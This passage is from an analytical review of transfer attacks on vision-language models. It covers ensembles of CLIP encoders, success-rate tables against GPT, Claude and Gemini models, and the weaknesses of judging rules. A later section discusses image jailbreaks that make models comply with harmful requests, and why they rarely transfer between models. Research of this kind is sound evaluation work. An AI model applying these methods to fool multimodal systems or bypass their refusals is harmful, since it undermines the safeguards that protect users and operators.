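The next step was to replace the classifiers with surrogates that resemble the image-processing part of a multimodal model. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on pictures and their captions. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and training brings the embeddings of matching pictures and captions close together. Many vision-language models use this kind of image encoder to process images.

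An embedding has no true class and no margin, so the attacker needs a different goal. They choose a target picture, such as a photograph of a cat, and alter the original image until its embedding resembles the target picture's. With eₖ(x) as the embedding from surrogate k, the attack minimises

(1/T) · Σₖ distance( eₖ(x), eₖ(x_target) )

while keeping every pixel within the bound. The distance is usually based on the cosine between the two embeddings. The printed formula minimises a similarity instead, which would push the embeddings apart if read literally, but the text describes the goal as minimising their distance.

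The attacker averages the distances rather than the embeddings because two encoders may produce embeddings of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the tenth number in one has no particular connection to the tenth number in the other. Logits can be averaged directly because the tenth logit of every ImageNet classifier refers to the same class.

This makes the encoder attack similar to loss averaging, but it has no softmax, so a surrogate's influence doesn't vanish because it is very confident. Multiplying all of an encoder's outputs by ten doesn't change the cosine either, so the attack avoids the implicit weighting caused by differences in logit scale. An encoder whose cosine responds more steeply to the pixels can still dominate the average.

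The ensemble contained 12 public encoders, but it was less varied than one might expect from its size. Eleven of the encoders were vision transformers, and seven were trained on the same collection of captioned images, LAION-2B.

### Commercial models and the rule for success

The researchers used these encoders to attack five commercial models, which they did not query while building the images. The first version reports success rates of over 90% on OpenAI's GPT models with a bound of 16. The table gives the results for three of the five targets. The means are simple averages over the five labels.

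| Target | Mean, bound of 8 | Mean, bound of 16 | Easiest label, bound of 16 | Hardest label, bound of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% | cat, 99% | car, 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 86% | cat, 99% | car, 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% | cat, 91% | car, 42% |

The 90% figure is accurate for cats, ships and birds. The success rate for deer was just under 90% on both GPT models, and for cars it was only about 50%, so 86% is a fairer summary. Halving the perturbation bound nearly halves the mean success rates.

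The rule for success was also looser than in the earlier test. A GPT model judged whether the description mentioned the target object, but no longer checked for mentions of noise or editing. A reply such as "a dog with a faint cat-like pattern over its fur" could therefore count as a success, even though it correctly described both the photograph and the tampering.

At a bound of 8, success rates were about 10% higher under the looser rule than under the stricter one. Even under the stricter rule, most labels had success rates above 30%. The difference between the rules could well be larger at 16, where the changes are easier to see. Some of the original photographs may have contained a car or a bird, and running the same judge on unaltered photographs would show how many successes came from that.

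Using a language model as the judge is less of a worry because it read only the text of each description, so the altered image couldn't fool it directly.

The revised version reports a success rate of more than 80% on GPT-4o and singles out Claude 3.5 Sonnet as exceptionally resilient, which doesn't fit well with the 73% in the first version. The order of the models is the same, but the description of Claude has changed so much that the attack, the judging or both must have changed. Any of these percentages could mislead if quoted without the rule for counting a success.

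### Changes that start to look like the target

As the ensemble grew, the perturbations became easier for people to interpret. With a bound of 64, far too large for a subtle attack, images built against the 64 classifiers showed fur for cats, tyres for cars, antlers for deer and feathers for birds. The researchers argue that larger ensembles learn features the models share instead of features specific to a few.

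A pattern that fools 64 different classifiers apparently has to look at least a little like the target object. This complicates the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, in which models share fragile patterns that people don't notice. The resemblance also makes success harder to define for a model that writes descriptions, because mentioning a deer is partly correct if the image contains visible traces of antlers.

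The bounds of 8 and 16 are still small enough for a person to recognise the original object, so the altered images still count as adversarial. But attacks that use these larger ensembles may be less subtle in exchange for better transfer. A study that asked people to describe the same altered images would help to show how much subtlety is lost.

### Newer commercial models

Later attacks on image encoders transfer to newer commercial models, but very unevenly. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares an existing attack, M-Attack, with an improved version. Both change the image so that models describe it wrongly. The improved version includes a refined ensemble of encoders that divide the image into patches of different sizes.

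| Target | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 97% |
| Claude 4.0 | 8% | 30% |

These models are from 2025. The 98% on GPT-5 doesn't mean it was easier to fool than GPT-4o, because the attacks were different. Within the table, though, results vary much more between targets than between methods.

The improved attack multiplied the ratio of successes to failures by about five on Claude 4.0 and about seven on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These gains are similar, so Claude's much lower success rate mostly reflects its lower starting rate. An earlier Claude model was also the hardest of the three to fool in the 2024 results. Claude's image encoder might have less in common with the public ones, or the model might be better at recognising a doctored image. Both explanations are hard to test from outside.

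*X-Transfer Attacks*, by Huang, Erfani and colleagues, provides more direct evidence that encoders share weaknesses. It reports a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker can add to many different photographs. The pattern fooled various CLIP encoders and vision-language models built on them, across different tasks and kinds of image. Since the pattern doesn't depend on the photograph, it can't be exploiting a quirk of one image.

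Success rates in papers may still overstate the danger to deployed services. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks on cloud image classifiers and found them less effective than earlier papers had reported, because of several common evaluation mistakes. It mainly covers query attacks, some of which were reported to succeed more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. The differences between judging rules in the GPT-4o test show that evaluations of transfer attacks can have similar problems.

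### Image jailbreaks that do not transfer

An image jailbreak is an altered image that makes a vision-language model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Ensemble attacks produce very different results for this goal than for making a model misdescribe an image.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 open models, including 18 trained for the study. Images built against one or several models reliably jailbroke those models but had little or no effect on others. It made no difference whether the target shared an image encoder or language model with the surrogates, or had received safety training.

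Attacks transferred partially only between models with the same starting point and slightly different training data, and between different training stages of a single model. In both cases, the target was nearly a copy of the surrogate.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that even images built against eight varied models hardly transferred. If success with one surrogate is near zero and eight do no better, these attacks don't show the steady gain that classifiers showed with each doubling of the number of surrogates. Larger ensembles might behave differently, but these results give little reason to expect it.

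The paper contrasts attacks on the data that models receive with attacks on their internal representations. Its text-only jailbreaks for 16 vision-language models did transfer, and they seemed to transfer better to models built on the same language model.

To see why the difference could matter, suppose two models are identical except that they store their internal numbers in a different order, and refusal depends on the first number in one and the second in the other. A sentence passes through each model's own processing, so a wording that weakens refusal in one also weakens it in the other. Lowering the first internal number directly would work only on the first model.

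An image falls between the two categories. Its pixels are ordinary input, but the encoder converts them into internal numbers that the language model processes, and an attacker can search for combinations of these numbers that no normal picture or sentence would produce. Such a combination may affect only the models used to find it.

This also suggests why misdescription attacks do better. They push the image's embedding towards that of a real picture, and other encoders have learned to recognise the same kind of picture. A jailbreak that aims for a particular response has no comparable target that other models share. The explanation fits the results so far, but none of these studies changes the goal while keeping the surrogates and the attack the same.

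Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, dispute that image jailbreaks inherently transfer poorly. They blame earlier failures on overfitting to a single surrogate, and report strong transfer after restricting the image patterns and defining the attack's goal by meaning instead of exact wording. Overfitting to one model can't fully explain the failures, because ensembles of eight models failed too. The looser goal may matter more than the image restrictions, because it gives the attack a target that different models could plausibly have in common.
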